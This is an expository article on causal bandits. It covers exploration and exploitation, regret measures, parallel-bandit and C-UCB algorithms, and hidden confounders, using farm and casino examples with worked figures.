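# Exploration and exploitation when a reinforcement learner must also learn a causal model

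## The problem: acting for reward and acting to learn causes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a learner can find good actions by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a reward, and adjusts what it does next. Because it starts without knowing which actions are good, it must choose at every step between taking the action that looks best so far (exploitation) and trying another to learn more (exploration). Causal inference is a separate field that studies what would happen if someone changed one part of a system. The two fields meet when a learner does not know how its environment works. It can then use an action to find out what causes what, but the most informative action may bring a low reward.

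*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) illustrates the problem with a farmer who wants high yields. She knows her crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture, but she does not know how the three combine. Each season she has the time and money to control at most one of them. She can set the temperature low or high with shade or heat lamps, remove or add the nutrient through her choice of fertiliser, or keep the soil dry or wet with rain covers or irrigation. This gives her six interventions, plus the option of leaving the field alone. At the end of the season she sees the values of all three variables and the harvest.

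Lattimore and colleagues ask how a farmer can find the best intervention in a limited number of seasons. A farmer who has to live off the harvest in the meantime has an older and somewhat different problem.

### Bandits

If we ignore what the farmer knows about causes, she faces a multi-armed bandit problem. The learner has K actions, called arms, and pulls one per round for T rounds, where T is the horizon. Each arm i gives a random reward with an unknown mean μ_i. The highest mean is μ*, and the gap between arm i and the best arm is Δ_i = μ* − μ_i. The learner's cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms it pulled over the T rounds, which is the expected reward it lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

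A bandit is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem because a pull in one round does not change the situation in the next. In general, actions also change the state of the environment, and the learner needs a policy, a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far.

One of two basic bandit rules that recur throughout the field is UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each arm and pulls the one with the highest score. The score is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus, typically something like √(2 log(1/δ)/n_i), where n_i is the number of times arm i has been pulled and δ is a small tolerated chance of error. The learner may therefore pull an arm because its average reward is high or because the learner knows little about it. As the learner pulls a bad arm more, the arm's bonus shrinks and the learner chooses it less often.

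Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without bonuses. The learner keeps a probability distribution over models of the environment. Each round, it draws one model at random from this distribution and takes the action that is best in that model. If rewards are successes or failures and the learner starts with uniform beliefs, an arm with three successes in four pulls gets a random score from a Beta(4, 2) distribution. These scores vary widely at first, so the learner tries many arms, and it tries fewer as the scores settle.

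### What exploration costs

A cruder rule, explore-then-commit, makes the trade-off easier to see. It pulls each arm m times, then pulls the arm with the highest average reward in every remaining round. Suppose there are two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, and both arms' rewards are 1-sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance 1.

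Exploration costs mΔ, since m of the pulls go to the worse arm. The learner then commits to the wrong arm if the worse arm's average happens to come out on top. With m pulls of each arm, the chance of that is at most exp(−mΔ²/4), and the mistake costs at most TΔ. So the cumulative regret is at most

mΔ + TΔ·exp(−mΔ²/4).

With a gap of 0.1 and a horizon of 10,000, the bound comes to the following.

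| Pulls per arm (m) | Cost of exploring | Bound on cost of a wrong commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 779 | 789 |
| 1,288 | 129 | 40 | 169 |
| 4,000 | 400 | less than 1 | 400 |

The middle row minimises this bound. The minimum is at m = (4/Δ²)·log(TΔ²/4), which is 1,288 here, so the learner should spend about a quarter of its rounds exploring.

The last column gives bounds, and the top one is loose. A learner that chose an action by a single coin flip and kept to it for 10,000 rounds would lose 500 on average, which is less than 789. If the rewards are exactly normal with variance 1, the expected regret for the three rows is about 245, 133 and 400. These values follow the same pattern as the bounds, because a learner that explores too little risks repeating the worse action for a long time, and one that explores too much spends many rounds on that action while still exploring.

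The formula for m contains the gap, but a learner that knew the gap would already know a good deal about the answer. If the learner sets m from the horizon alone, its regret can grow as fast as T^(2/3). UCB does better without knowing the gap. On a given problem, its regret grows only with log T, as a sum of terms proportional to log(T)/Δ_i. On the worst problem for a given horizon, its regret is at most a constant times √(KT log T). *Stochastic bandits*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, gives both UCB bounds.

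### Causal models and interventions

None of this uses what the farmer knows about her field. A bandit algorithm treats "irrigate" and "heat lamps" as unrelated actions, while a causal model connects them.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the learner's environment as a fully specified structural causal model. The learner works with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and contains no cycles. The graph doesn't show how strong each effect is or whether it is positive or negative.

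Now change the farmer's story slightly. Leave the nutrient aside and suppose that cloud cover drives both temperature and moisture:

- cloud cover = noise
- temperature = f(cloud cover)
- moisture = g(cloud cover, noise)
- yield = h(temperature, moisture, noise)

The graph has arrows from cloud cover to temperature and to moisture, and from each of those to yield. Temperature and moisture are the parents of the reward.

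An intervention sets a variable from outside. Irrigating to keep the soil wet, written do(moisture = wet), deletes the equation for moisture, puts the constant "wet" in its place, and leaves the other equations as they were. In the graph, the arrow from cloud cover to moisture disappears. In terms of probabilities, the joint distribution of the four variables is a product of four factors,

P(cloud) · P(temperature | cloud) · P(moisture | cloud) · P(yield | temperature, moisture),

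and the intervention strikes out the third factor and sets moisture to wet in the fourth. This is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without fixing it. Mulch, for instance, might leave the soil wet in half of all sunny seasons where it would otherwise be wet in a tenth of them.

### Why watching can mislead

Suppose the farmer inherits records of 1,000 seasons in which nobody touched the field. Half were cloudy and cool, half sunny and warm.

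| Weather | Soil | Seasons | Good harvests | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, cool | Wet | 450 | 225 | 0.50 |
| Cloudy, cool | Dry | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Sunny, warm | Wet | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Sunny, warm | Dry | 450 | 270 | 0.60 |

Of the 500 seasons with wet soil, 270 brought a good harvest, so P(good | wet) = 0.54. Of the 500 with dry soil, 280 did, so P(good | dry) = 0.56, and dry soil looks slightly better.

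It is in fact a good deal worse. Within each kind of weather, wet soil raises the chance of a good harvest by 0.30. The totals hide this because wet soil mostly comes with clouds, and clouds bring cold. Irrigation would wet the soil without bringing the clouds. Half of the irrigated seasons would still be sunny, so

P(good | do(wet)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70,

and by the same sum P(good | do(dry)) = 0.40. The records show a difference of −0.02 where the effect of acting is +0.30. Mulch would fall in between, at 0.61, against 0.55 for leaving the field alone.

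Bareinboim and colleagues assign the two quantities to different layers of questions, which they label seeing and doing. A reinforcement learner needs answers about doing, but it can sometimes get them by seeing. In the original farm example from Lattimore and colleagues, the three variables vary independently and each affects yield directly, so P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)) are equal, and a season of watching is as good as an experiment for any value that occurs. In the cloudy version, the farmer can still recover 0.70 from her records if she wrote down the temperature, by averaging over the weather in its natural proportions, as in the calculation above.

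This repair can fail in two ways. One is a shortage of data. If cloudy seasons never had dry soil, the second row of the table would be empty, and she could not calculate the missing 0.20 from the other entries. She would have to put up rain covers to estimate it. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a variable that always copies its cause, so a learner that only watches will never see the two differ.

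The other failure, which is worse, occurs when the records contain only moisture and yield. Cloud cover is then a hidden common cause, an unobserved variable that affects two observed ones. Another thousand seasons of records would pin down 0.54 and 0.56 more precisely but would not help the farmer estimate 0.70 and 0.40. Many methods assume that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption called causal sufficiency. Here, that assumption would lead her to keep her soil dry.

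### Three goals

The right measure of a learner's performance depends on the learner's purpose. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients and every wrong treatment does harm, so the right measure is cumulative regret. A company testing formulas for a skin cream has a test phase and then a sales phase, and it cares only about the formula it ends up selling. The right measure for the company is simple regret, the gap in expected reward between the best arm and the arm the learner recommends after the experiment ends. Pulling bad arms during the test does not in itself add to simple regret.

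Lattimore and colleagues use simple regret for their farmer because they think it fits cases such as drug and policy testing, where an experimenter has a fixed budget and must then settle on one policy indefinitely. Simple regret penalises small mistakes less than the probability of choosing the wrong arm does, because a learner that cannot tell two nearly identical arms apart may choose wrongly half the time and still have almost no regret. Simple regret is also harder to analyse, and *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes it as the least understood measure of pure exploration.

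A third goal is to learn the correct causal graph. The learner does well if the arrows in its final graph match the true ones, regardless of how much reward it earned. A soil scientist on the same farm might accept ten seasons of ruined crops to establish that clouds affect moisture.

### Does low cumulative regret hurt simple regret?

The relation between the two kinds of regret has caused some confusion, and the same confusion arises with causal graphs.

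A guarantee of low cumulative regret can be turned into a guarantee of low simple regret. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz do this by recommending each arm, when the experiment ends, with probability equal to its share of the pulls. The expected simple regret then equals the expected cumulative regret divided by T. Since UCB's cumulative regret is never worse than about √(KT log T), its simple regret is never worse than about √(K log T / T). No algorithm can achieve simple regret below (1/20)·√(K/T) on every problem, so UCB is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case result on both measures at once. Lattimore and colleagues cite Bubeck and colleagues when they remark in passing that low cumulative regret cannot guarantee low simple regret, but taken literally, that is too strong.

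What Bubeck and colleagues prove is a statement about a fixed problem as the horizon grows. Take any algorithm whose expected cumulative regret stays within a constant multiple of some function ε(T) on every problem with success-or-failure rewards. Then take any three or more arms with distinct success rates, none equal to 1. For some ordering of those arms, the expected simple regret is at least

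(Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(T)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) compresses the relation to one line: simple regret is at least exp(−C × cumulative regret). For UCB, ε(T) is log T, and the lower bound becomes a power of T. Pulling all arms equally often and recommending the one with the best average does far better in the long run, because its simple regret falls exponentially.

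The proof uses the fact that any arm with a success rate below 1 can produce an unbroken run of failures. If the learner pulls an arm only about log T times, the chance of such a run shrinks only as a power of T. When the best and worst arms have both produced nothing but failures, the learner cannot tell them apart and will sometimes recommend the wrong arm. Pulling all arms equally would make such a run exponentially unlikely, but an algorithm with low cumulative regret cannot do this, because it keeps its regret low by rarely pulling the arms that look bad.

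Both statements are true because one is about a fixed problem as T grows, and the other is about the hardest problem for a fixed T, where the gaps are roughly √(K/T). With gaps that small, UCB cannot rule out any arm, so it keeps pulling all of them and gets enough data on each. On easier problems, UCB pulls the bad arms too rarely, which makes its simple regret worse, but simple regret is already very small by then.

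In an example with three arms, rewards lie between 0 and 1, one arm's mean reward is 0.1 higher than that of the other two, and the horizon is 100,000 rounds. For a version of UCB with bonus √(2 log t / n_i) in round t, the bounds of Bubeck and colleagues give the following.

| Rule | Cumulative regret | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pulls, recommend the best average | 6,667 | below 10⁻¹⁴⁵ |
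| UCB, recommend the most-pulled arm | at most 1,843 | at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Equal pulls make simple regret smaller by well over a hundred orders of magnitude, but the absolute improvement is only three parts in a billion. They also earn at least 4,800 less reward, so hardly anyone would consider the improvement worthwhile.

Bubeck and colleagues advise reading their theorem only as an asymptotic result, and note that by the time equal pulls overtake UCB, the simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent. In their simulations with 20 arms, averaged over 10,000 runs, the UCB-based rules did better at moderate horizons. Equal pulls give each arm a twentieth of the budget, while UCB soon concentrates on the few arms that might be best. At short horizons the results were unclear.

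### What knowledge of the graph is worth

The two kinds of regret are this compatible because they depend on the same data. Pulling an arm earns reward and also provides evidence of how good that arm is. But actions that earn reward don't, in general, also reveal the causal graph. The intervention that reveals an arrow may be one that no reward-seeking learner would choose, and in some problems earning reward and learning the graph provably conflict.

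Lattimore and colleagues assume that the farmer already knows the causal graph. She can then use the outcome of one action to judge others, and their algorithm for her case does this effectively. They leave the case of an unknown graph to future work, and expect that learning a completely unknown model while also estimating rewards would be much harder.

The farmer whose records contain only moisture and yield considers two causal graphs. In the first, moisture affects yield and the two have no common cause, so her records give the correct figures, 0.54 for irrigation and 0.56 for rain covers. In the second, clouds affect both moisture and yield, and the correct figures are 0.70 for irrigation and 0.40 for rain covers. Leaving the field alone gives 0.55 under either graph. Suppose she could leave it alone for one season, set up instruments, and learn for certain which graph is right.

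If she gives the two graphs even odds, irrigation has an expected value of 0.62, and she gives up 0.07 of a good harvest in the season she spends measuring. If the instruments show that clouds are at work, she will keep irrigating. If they rule clouds out, she will switch to covers and gain 0.02 a season. Although the graphs give very different accounts of her field, learning which is right gains her only 0.01 a season on average, so she needs seven more seasons to break even.

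Now suppose she thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that clouds are involved. Covers look best, at 0.552, and taking the measurement loses her 0.002. One time in twenty, it will save her from a mistake that would lose her 0.30 a season, so it gains her an average of 0.015 a season. The average gain from the same measurement now exceeds the loss in the first season afterward, even though she started out much more confident about the graph.

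Even these calculations slightly overstate the value of the instruments, because irrigating is itself an experiment. A learner that irrigated for many seasons would gradually find out whether the success rate was 0.70 or 0.54, while still harvesting crops. A purely informative action is worth taking only if its value exceeds both the reward it gives up and the value of what the learner would have found out while acting for reward. The question is how much reward an action can add over the remaining rounds if it yields only knowledge of the graph.

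## What a known causal graph saves: one action informs about others

Suppose the farmer leaves her field alone for a season, and at harvest she finds that the soil was wet, the weather warm and the nutrient plentiful. In the original version of her farm, where these three vary independently, that harvest gives her a data point on irrigation, heat lamps and fertiliser, three of her six interventions, even though she used none of them. This is called information sharing, because data from one arm improve the estimate of another arm's mean reward. Basic UCB cannot do this because it treats the arms as unrelated.

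The problem resembles a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some variables before it acts. A farmer who knew the weather in advance could irrigate in dry seasons and use heat lamps in cold ones, so she would look for the best action for each kind of season. In the causal bandit of Lattimore and colleagues, she sees the temperature, nutrient level and moisture only at harvest. She therefore looks for the one action that is best on average, and uses the extra variables to learn about arms she did not pull. A reviewer of the paper objected that the farmer could inspect her field first, or use last season's readings as context. Inspecting first would make the problem a contextual bandit, but last season's readings would not help as context, because in this model each season's values are independent of the last.

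### The parallel bandit

Lattimore and colleagues generalise the farm to what they call the parallel bandit. It has N independent binary variables, X_1 to X_N, that directly affect a reward of 0 or 1. When nobody intervenes, X_i equals 1 with probability q_i. The learner can set one variable to 0 or 1, or do nothing, so it has 2N + 1 arms. The chance of a reward may depend on the N values in any way, including through interactions. As on the original farm, if the learner does nothing and X_i happens to equal 1, it learns as much about the effect of setting X_i to 1 as if it had set X_i itself.

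Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Do nothing for the first T/2 rounds, and record all the variables and the reward.
2. For each arm do(X_i = j), average the reward over the rounds in which X_i happened to equal j.
3. Estimate every q_i, compute a cut-off 1/m from the estimates, and list the arms whose value occurred in at most that share of rounds.
4. Divide the other T/2 rounds equally among the listed arms, and replace their estimates with the averages from these pulls.
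5. Recommend the arm with the highest estimate.

The cut-off determines how many arms the learner must explore. Let I_τ be the set of variables whose rarer value has a probability below 1/τ. The quantity m(q) is the smallest whole number τ from 2 to N for which I_τ contains at most τ variables.

This definition balances the two halves of the experiment. A value with a probability of at least 1/m appears about T/(2m) times or more while the learner only observes. At most m values are rarer than that, so each of them gets at least T/(2m) deliberate pulls. Every arm therefore gets roughly T/(2m) data points or more, whereas pulling all arms equally would give each about T/(2N).

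Because estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of data points, the algorithm's simple regret is at most of order √((m/T)·log(NT/m)), while a learner that ignores the graph cannot guarantee better than order √(N/T). Lattimore and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(m/T), so theirs is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. Their proof uses a case where one arm among the m rarest values is slightly better than the others, and the learner does not know which. These values seldom occur on their own, and T rounds allow few deliberate pulls of each, so the learner will sometimes miss the better arm if its advantage is only about √(m/T).

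### Fifty causes

In an example with 50 binary causes, 47 are balanced and three equal 1 only 1% of the time. Those three have a value rarer than 1/2, which is one variable too many for τ = 2. The same three have a value rarer than 1/3, which τ = 3 allows, so m(q) = 3. The rate improves by a factor of √(50/3), or about 4. With 600 rounds, the arms get roughly these numbers of data points.

| Value | From 300 rounds of watching | From 300 rounds of experiments | From 600 rounds of equal pulls, without the graph |
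|---|---|---|---|
| Either value of a balanced variable | 150 | 0 | 6 |
| Common value of an unbalanced variable | 297 | 0 | 6 |
| Rare value of an unbalanced variable | 3 | 100 | 6 |

With the graph, the arm with the least data has 100 data points instead of 6. A learner without the graph would need about 17 times as many rounds to match this.

If each of the 50 causes instead equals 1 only 1% of the time, m(q) = 50. Watching still gives three data points on each rare value, but the learner must divide its 300 experiments among 50 arms, which is six pulls each. It could have had six pulls each without the graph, so the graph no longer provides a gain. This happens only when the values are very rare. If each cause equalled 1 in a tenth of rounds, m(q) would be 10 and the rate would still improve by a factor of about 2.2. One reviewer described m as the "effective number of arms", which is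 a good way to read it.

### When the graph makes things worse

In simulations, a learner with the graph can do worse than one without it, although the bounds suggest that it can at worst break even. Lattimore and colleagues used 50 variables and 400 rounds, and averaged over 10,000 runs. They made m of the variables equal 0 unless the learner set them to 1, and made the rest equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting one particular variable among the m to 1 raised the chance of a reward from 0.5 to 0.8, and every other arm stayed at 0.5. They compared their algorithm with UCB, Thompson sampling and Successive Reject, which ignores the graph and drops the worst-looking arm at the end of each phase. The causal algorithm did far better when m was small and lost its advantage as m approached 50.

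Rawat (2026) reran this design with 2,000 runs in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* and reports the results. The pulls per rare arm below follow from the design. Every wrong recommendation has a regret of exactly 0.3, so dividing the mean regret by 0.3 gives the share of runs that ended with the wrong arm.

| m | Pulls per rare arm | Simple regret of the causal algorithm | Runs with the wrong arm |
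|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 8 | 25 | 0.017 | 6% |
| 24 | 8 | 0.172 | 57% |
| 48 | 4 | 0.263 | 88% |

Successive Reject had a regret of 0.168 at m = 2 and 0.164 at m = 48, which means it chose a wrong arm in about 55% of runs. Using the graph reduced regret substantially at m = 8, made no difference at m = 24, and increased regret at m = 48.

A short calculation explains the last row. With four pulls per arm, about three of the 47 useless rare arms will succeed on all four by luck, while the good arm has only a 41% chance of doing so. Successive Reject partly avoids this problem by moving its pulls away from arms that start badly. The causal algorithm ignores rewards when choosing what to try, so it pulls hopeless arms as often as promising ones.

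Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest dropping arms during the second half as soon as the data rule them out. They note that this would not improve the worst-case bound, which is already optimal. One reviewer concluded that the bound gives an incomplete picture, since an algorithm can be nearly optimal by this standard without looking at any reward until the end. I_τ and m(q) describe how much data the graph provides without extra actions, and a learner still has to use its remaining rounds well.

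### What watching costs, and what it misses

The algorithm treats observing and intervening as equally expensive, though observing is often cheaper in practice. In *Budgeted and Non-budgeted Causal Bandits*, Nair, Patil and Sinha (2020) give the learner a budget and make each intervention cost γ times as much as an observation. If p is the probability of the rarest value of any variable, a learner that only observes has the better guarantee once γ exceeds roughly 1/(p·m). In the example with three unbalanced causes, p is 0.01 and m is 3, so the learner should only observe if an intervention costs more than about 33 observations. The learner does not initially know p or m, so their algorithm spends half its budget on observations, uses them to estimate the threshold, and then decides how to spend the rest. Nair and colleagues also note that the parallel bandit algorithm works on any graph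 where the reward has no common cause with a variable the learner can set.

Common causes make watching less useful, even when the learner can see them. Suppose cloudy and sunny seasons are equally common, and each of a hundred variables equals 1 in 99% of cloudy seasons and 1% of sunny ones. Each variable equals 1 half the time, so the overall frequencies give m = 2. But the reward from setting a variable to 1 is an average over both kinds of season, and the learner rarely sees a sunny season in which the variable equals 1.

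Song, Rini and Xu (2021) analyse this case in *Hierarchical Causal Bandit*. They prove that, for some reward functions, data from the easy context does not fill the gaps in the hard one, even though the variables affect the reward in the same way in both. They also prove that the worst context largely determines the difficulty. In the example, their bounds give an effective number of arms between 25 and 100, up to constants and logarithmic factors, whereas the overall frequencies would have given two.

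### Reweighting data on a general graph

On other graphs, observing without intervening can be a poor way to collect data that informs about several actions. Lattimore and colleagues describe a chain in which each variable copies the one before it, and the first is 0 unless someone sets it, so observation alone never shows a 1. Setting the first variable to 1 turns the whole chain to 1, so one intervention provides data on do(X_i = 1) for every i.

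Their algorithm for general graphs uses the fact that an action can affect the reward only through the reward's parents. Suppose soil moisture is the only parent of yield, and the farmer has three actions. Sprinklers leave the soil wet in 90% of seasons, mulch in 70% and drainage in 10%. She never tries mulch, but uses sprinklers in half her seasons and drainage in the other half, so her soil is wet half the time.

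She can still estimate what mulch would do. It would produce wet soil 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as often as her records contain it, and dry soil 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as often. She therefore multiplies each wet-soil harvest by 1.4 and each dry-soil harvest by 0.6, and takes the average. If 80% of wet-soil harvests and 30% of dry-soil harvests are good, the result is

0.5 × 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.65,

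which is exactly what mulch would deliver, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3.

This is an importance-weighted estimator. In general, the learner takes each action b in a share η_b of the rounds, so the parents take the values z with probability Q(z) = Σ_b η_b·P(z | b). Its estimate for action a is

μ̂_a = (1/T)·Σ_t Y_t·R_a(z_t), with R_a(z) = P(z | a)/Q(z),

where Y_t is the reward in round t and z_t the values of its parents. The learner leaves out any round whose weight R_a exceeds a set limit. A combination of values that is common under a and rare in the data gets an enormous weight, and a single such round could swamp the average. Leaving it out makes the estimate slightly too low but much more stable.

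The learner chooses the shares η before the first round, to keep the largest expected weight as small as possible:

m(η) = max over a of E_a[R_a(z)],

where E_a is the expectation when the learner takes action a. For the farmer's even split, this is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64, so her three actions are about as hard to evaluate as 1.64 unrelated ones. With the best shares, m(η) never exceeds the number of arms, and in the parallel bandit it is at most 2m(q). The simple regret is again of order √(m/T), up to a logarithm, with m(η) in place of m(q).

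All of this requires the farmer to know the figures of 90%, 70% and 10% before she starts. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that they might come from earlier experiments on the same variables with a different outcome, or from passive records where the graph allows it. They call the assumption that the figures are known in advance "somewhat limiting". A reviewer called it "too strong an assumption to be meaningful", and two others also complained about it. The parallel bandit algorithm does not need this assumption, because its learner can estimate everything it needs by watching.

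Yabe, Hatano and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Bandits with Propagating Inference*, remove the assumption for general graphs with binary variables. Their learner uses a third of its rounds to estimate how each action affects the parents of every variable, and the rest to estimate how each variable responds to its parents. If no variable has more than a fixed number of parents, the effective number of arms is at most of order N², where N is the number of variables. This is a large reduction when the learner can set many variables at once, because the number of possible interventions then grows exponentially with N. If it can set only one variable at a time, there are just 2N + 1 arms, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement.

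### C-UCB: scoring causes instead of arms

These methods minimise simple regret, so they can spend half their rounds only observing. A farmer who lives off her harvests can't do that, because she depends on the harvest from every round. Lattimore and colleagues left open how to use the graph to keep cumulative regret low. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem with an algorithm called C-UCB (causal UCB).

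C-UCB computes UCB's averages and bonuses for each configuration of the reward's parents (each combination of values they can take) rather than for each arm.

1. For every configuration z, it computes UCB(z), the average reward seen with z plus the usual bonus, which shrinks as z occurs more often.
2. It scores each arm a by Σ_z UCB(z)·P(z | a).
3. It pulls the arm with the highest score, sees which configuration occurred, and updates that configuration only.

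Suppose the farmer's current scores are 0.9 for wet soil and 0.5 for dry. Sprinklers then score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, mulch 0.78 and drainage 0.54. She uses the sprinklers, and the harvest improves her estimates for all three actions whether the soil turns out wet or dry.

If the reward has n parents with k possible values each, the parents have kⁿ configurations, and the cumulative regret of C-UCB is at most of order √(kⁿT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of arms. If the learner can set or leave alone each of N variables, there may be as many as (k + 1)^N arms, and the corresponding bound for standard UCB is of order √((k + 1)^N·T). Lu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a causal version of Thompson sampling. Both causal algorithms use the graph only to identify the reward's parents, but they also need to know P(z | a) for every arm.

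Whether this helps depends on how many parents the reward has. C-UCB suits problems in which many possible actions all affect the reward through a few direct causes. In the parallel bandit with 50 causes, every variable is a parent, so there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) configurations but only 101 arms, and the bound for C-UCB is useless. The parallel bandit algorithm avoids this problem by estimating only the average reward for each arm, not the reward for each configuration.

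Lu and colleagues also show that standard UCB can do badly in such a case. In their example, only one of N binary variables affects the reward, but UCB's regret still grows roughly with √(3^N·T). This result is weaker than it looks because a third of the arms in the example are optimal, so a learner that picked 20 arms at random and used only those would almost certainly have a best one among them. The proof applies to UCB, Thompson sampling and similar rules, which explore every arm.

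Lu and colleagues measured this gain in simulations. Their main simulation has four variables with three values each, and each variable affects one binary parent of the reward. The learner can set any subset of the four variables but none of the parents, which gives 256 arms and 16 configurations of the parents. Within a few hundred rounds, the causal algorithms' regret, averaged over 20 runs, was less than a third of the standard algorithms'. The regret bounds differ by a factor of √(256/16) = 4, so this is about what one would expect. Lu and colleagues also raised the number of values per variable from two to six, which increased the number of arms from 81 to 2,401. The causal algorithms' regret after 5,000 rounds stayed flat as the number of arms increased, while the standard algorithms' regret kept growing.

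Nair and colleagues go further with a variant called C-UCB-2. Under the same assumptions, its expected cumulative regret stays below a problem-dependent constant however long the learner acts, whereas the regret of standard UCB grows with log T. If the best action leaves every configuration of the parents some chance of occurring, a learner that only exploits keeps receiving data on all of them, and so on every other arm. Eventually it no longer needs to explore separately. But if the best action fixes the parents at one configuration, exploiting provides no data on the others. Such differences between problems are hard to capture in a general bound, and *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), which shares data between arms in a similar way, also gives its general bound only as a worst-case guarantee.

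### Someone has to supply the graph

The graph lets the learner replace some of its exploration with observations it gets while taking other actions, but the knowledge in the graph must first be acquired. Drawing the parallel graph with 50 causes means claiming that, in all 1,225 pairs of causes, neither variable affects the other and the two share no common cause. It also means claiming that no hidden common cause links any of the 50 to the reward. In the simulations, the causal algorithms receive a correct graph, and C-UCB also receives the exact effect of every action on the reward's parents. The algorithms they are compared with receive neither. The experiments therefore show how much correct knowledge helps a learner that already has it. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) makes this prior knowledge explicit by listing what a learner might know in advance: nothing,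 the number of the reward's parents, the graph, or both.

Lu and colleagues also ran a simulation modelled on email campaigns at Adobe. The company chooses a product, a purpose and a time of day, then draws an email at random from a pool for that product and purpose. The reward is a click, and its parents are the length of the subject line, the template and the time of day. This gives 80 arms and 12 configurations. The causal algorithms again had much lower regret than the standard ones. The strong assumption about the parents is realistic here, because a company that owns the pool can count how many of its emails have short subject lines.

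The rest of the graph is harder to defend. It has no arrow from the product to the click, so it implies that an email about Photoshop and one about Acrobat are equally likely to get a click if they have the same template, subject line length and time of day. Counting emails cannot confirm this assumption. If customers prefer Photoshop, C-UCB will pool results from emails with different click rates, and its guarantee will no longer apply.

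## Hidden common causes and which interventions are worth trying

The farmer drew the wrong conclusion from her records of moisture and yield because cloud cover was a hidden common cause. She could have corrected the error by flipping a coin each season to choose between irrigation and rain covers, since randomised experiments give correct averages even when there are hidden common causes. But a learner can know the correct average for every arm and still miss some of the available reward, because hidden common causes also affect which actions are best.

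### The casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. A player is sober or drunk, the lights are off or blinking, and all four combinations are equally likely. Sober players choose machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink. Drunk players do the opposite. The players are unaware of this pattern, but the casino has studied it and fitted the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness. It sets these win rates:

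| Player | Lights | Natural choice | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the machine the player is about to choose pays out less often than the other. Half the people who choose machine 1 are sober with the lights off, and half are drunk with the lights blinking, so they win (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 15% of the time. The same sum gives 15% for machine 2.

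The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit players from the floor, assign each one a machine at random, and record the results. Under random assignment, each machine's win rate is the average of its whole column, 0.30, so the casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

Drunkenness and the lights are hidden common causes of the player's choice and the payout. Ordinary Thompson sampling, like the inspectors, overrides the player's choice and estimates P(win | do(machine)). It finds that both machines average 0.30, and more data cannot break the tie because the two averages are equal.

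A learner can do better if it records which machine the player was about to choose. Players inclined towards machine 1 win 15% of the time on it, but 45% of the time on machine 2 ((0.50 + 0.40)/2). For players inclined towards machine 2, the figures are reversed. Always playing the machine the player was not about to choose therefore wins 45% of the time. Someone who could see both the drunkenness and the lights could do no better, since the higher win rates in the four rows also average 45%.

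The learner is now comparing values of E[Y_a | x], the expected reward from machine a for a player who was about to choose x. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. This quantity belongs to the third, because it concerns what would have happened to people who chose one machine if they had played the other. A learner can still measure it by stopping each player just before the pull, recording which machine they were about to choose, and then assigning one at random.

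With two machines, the learner can calculate the answer from the figures above. Half of the players the inspectors send to machine 1 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. If the other half win on it at rate q, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45. The same calculation applies to machine 2, because neither the inspectors' data nor the customers' data distinguishes the machines. By combining the two datasets, the learner can therefore find the best rule, which is to play the machine the player would not have chosen.

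Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated this casino and another in which the two kinds of data favour different machines. In the second, machine 1 pays more to those who choose it than machine 2 pays to those who choose machine 2 (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 pays slightly more in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). Going against the inclination is again best, and wins 45% of the time. The table gives mean cumulative regret after 1,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs.

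| Learner | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, ignoring the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling, with the inclination as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The causal version also uses the player's inclination, but it starts with the win rates of ordinary customers, so it has little left to learn about following the inclination and can use its trials mainly to test going against it. It also lowers the score of whichever machine currently looks worse for that player.

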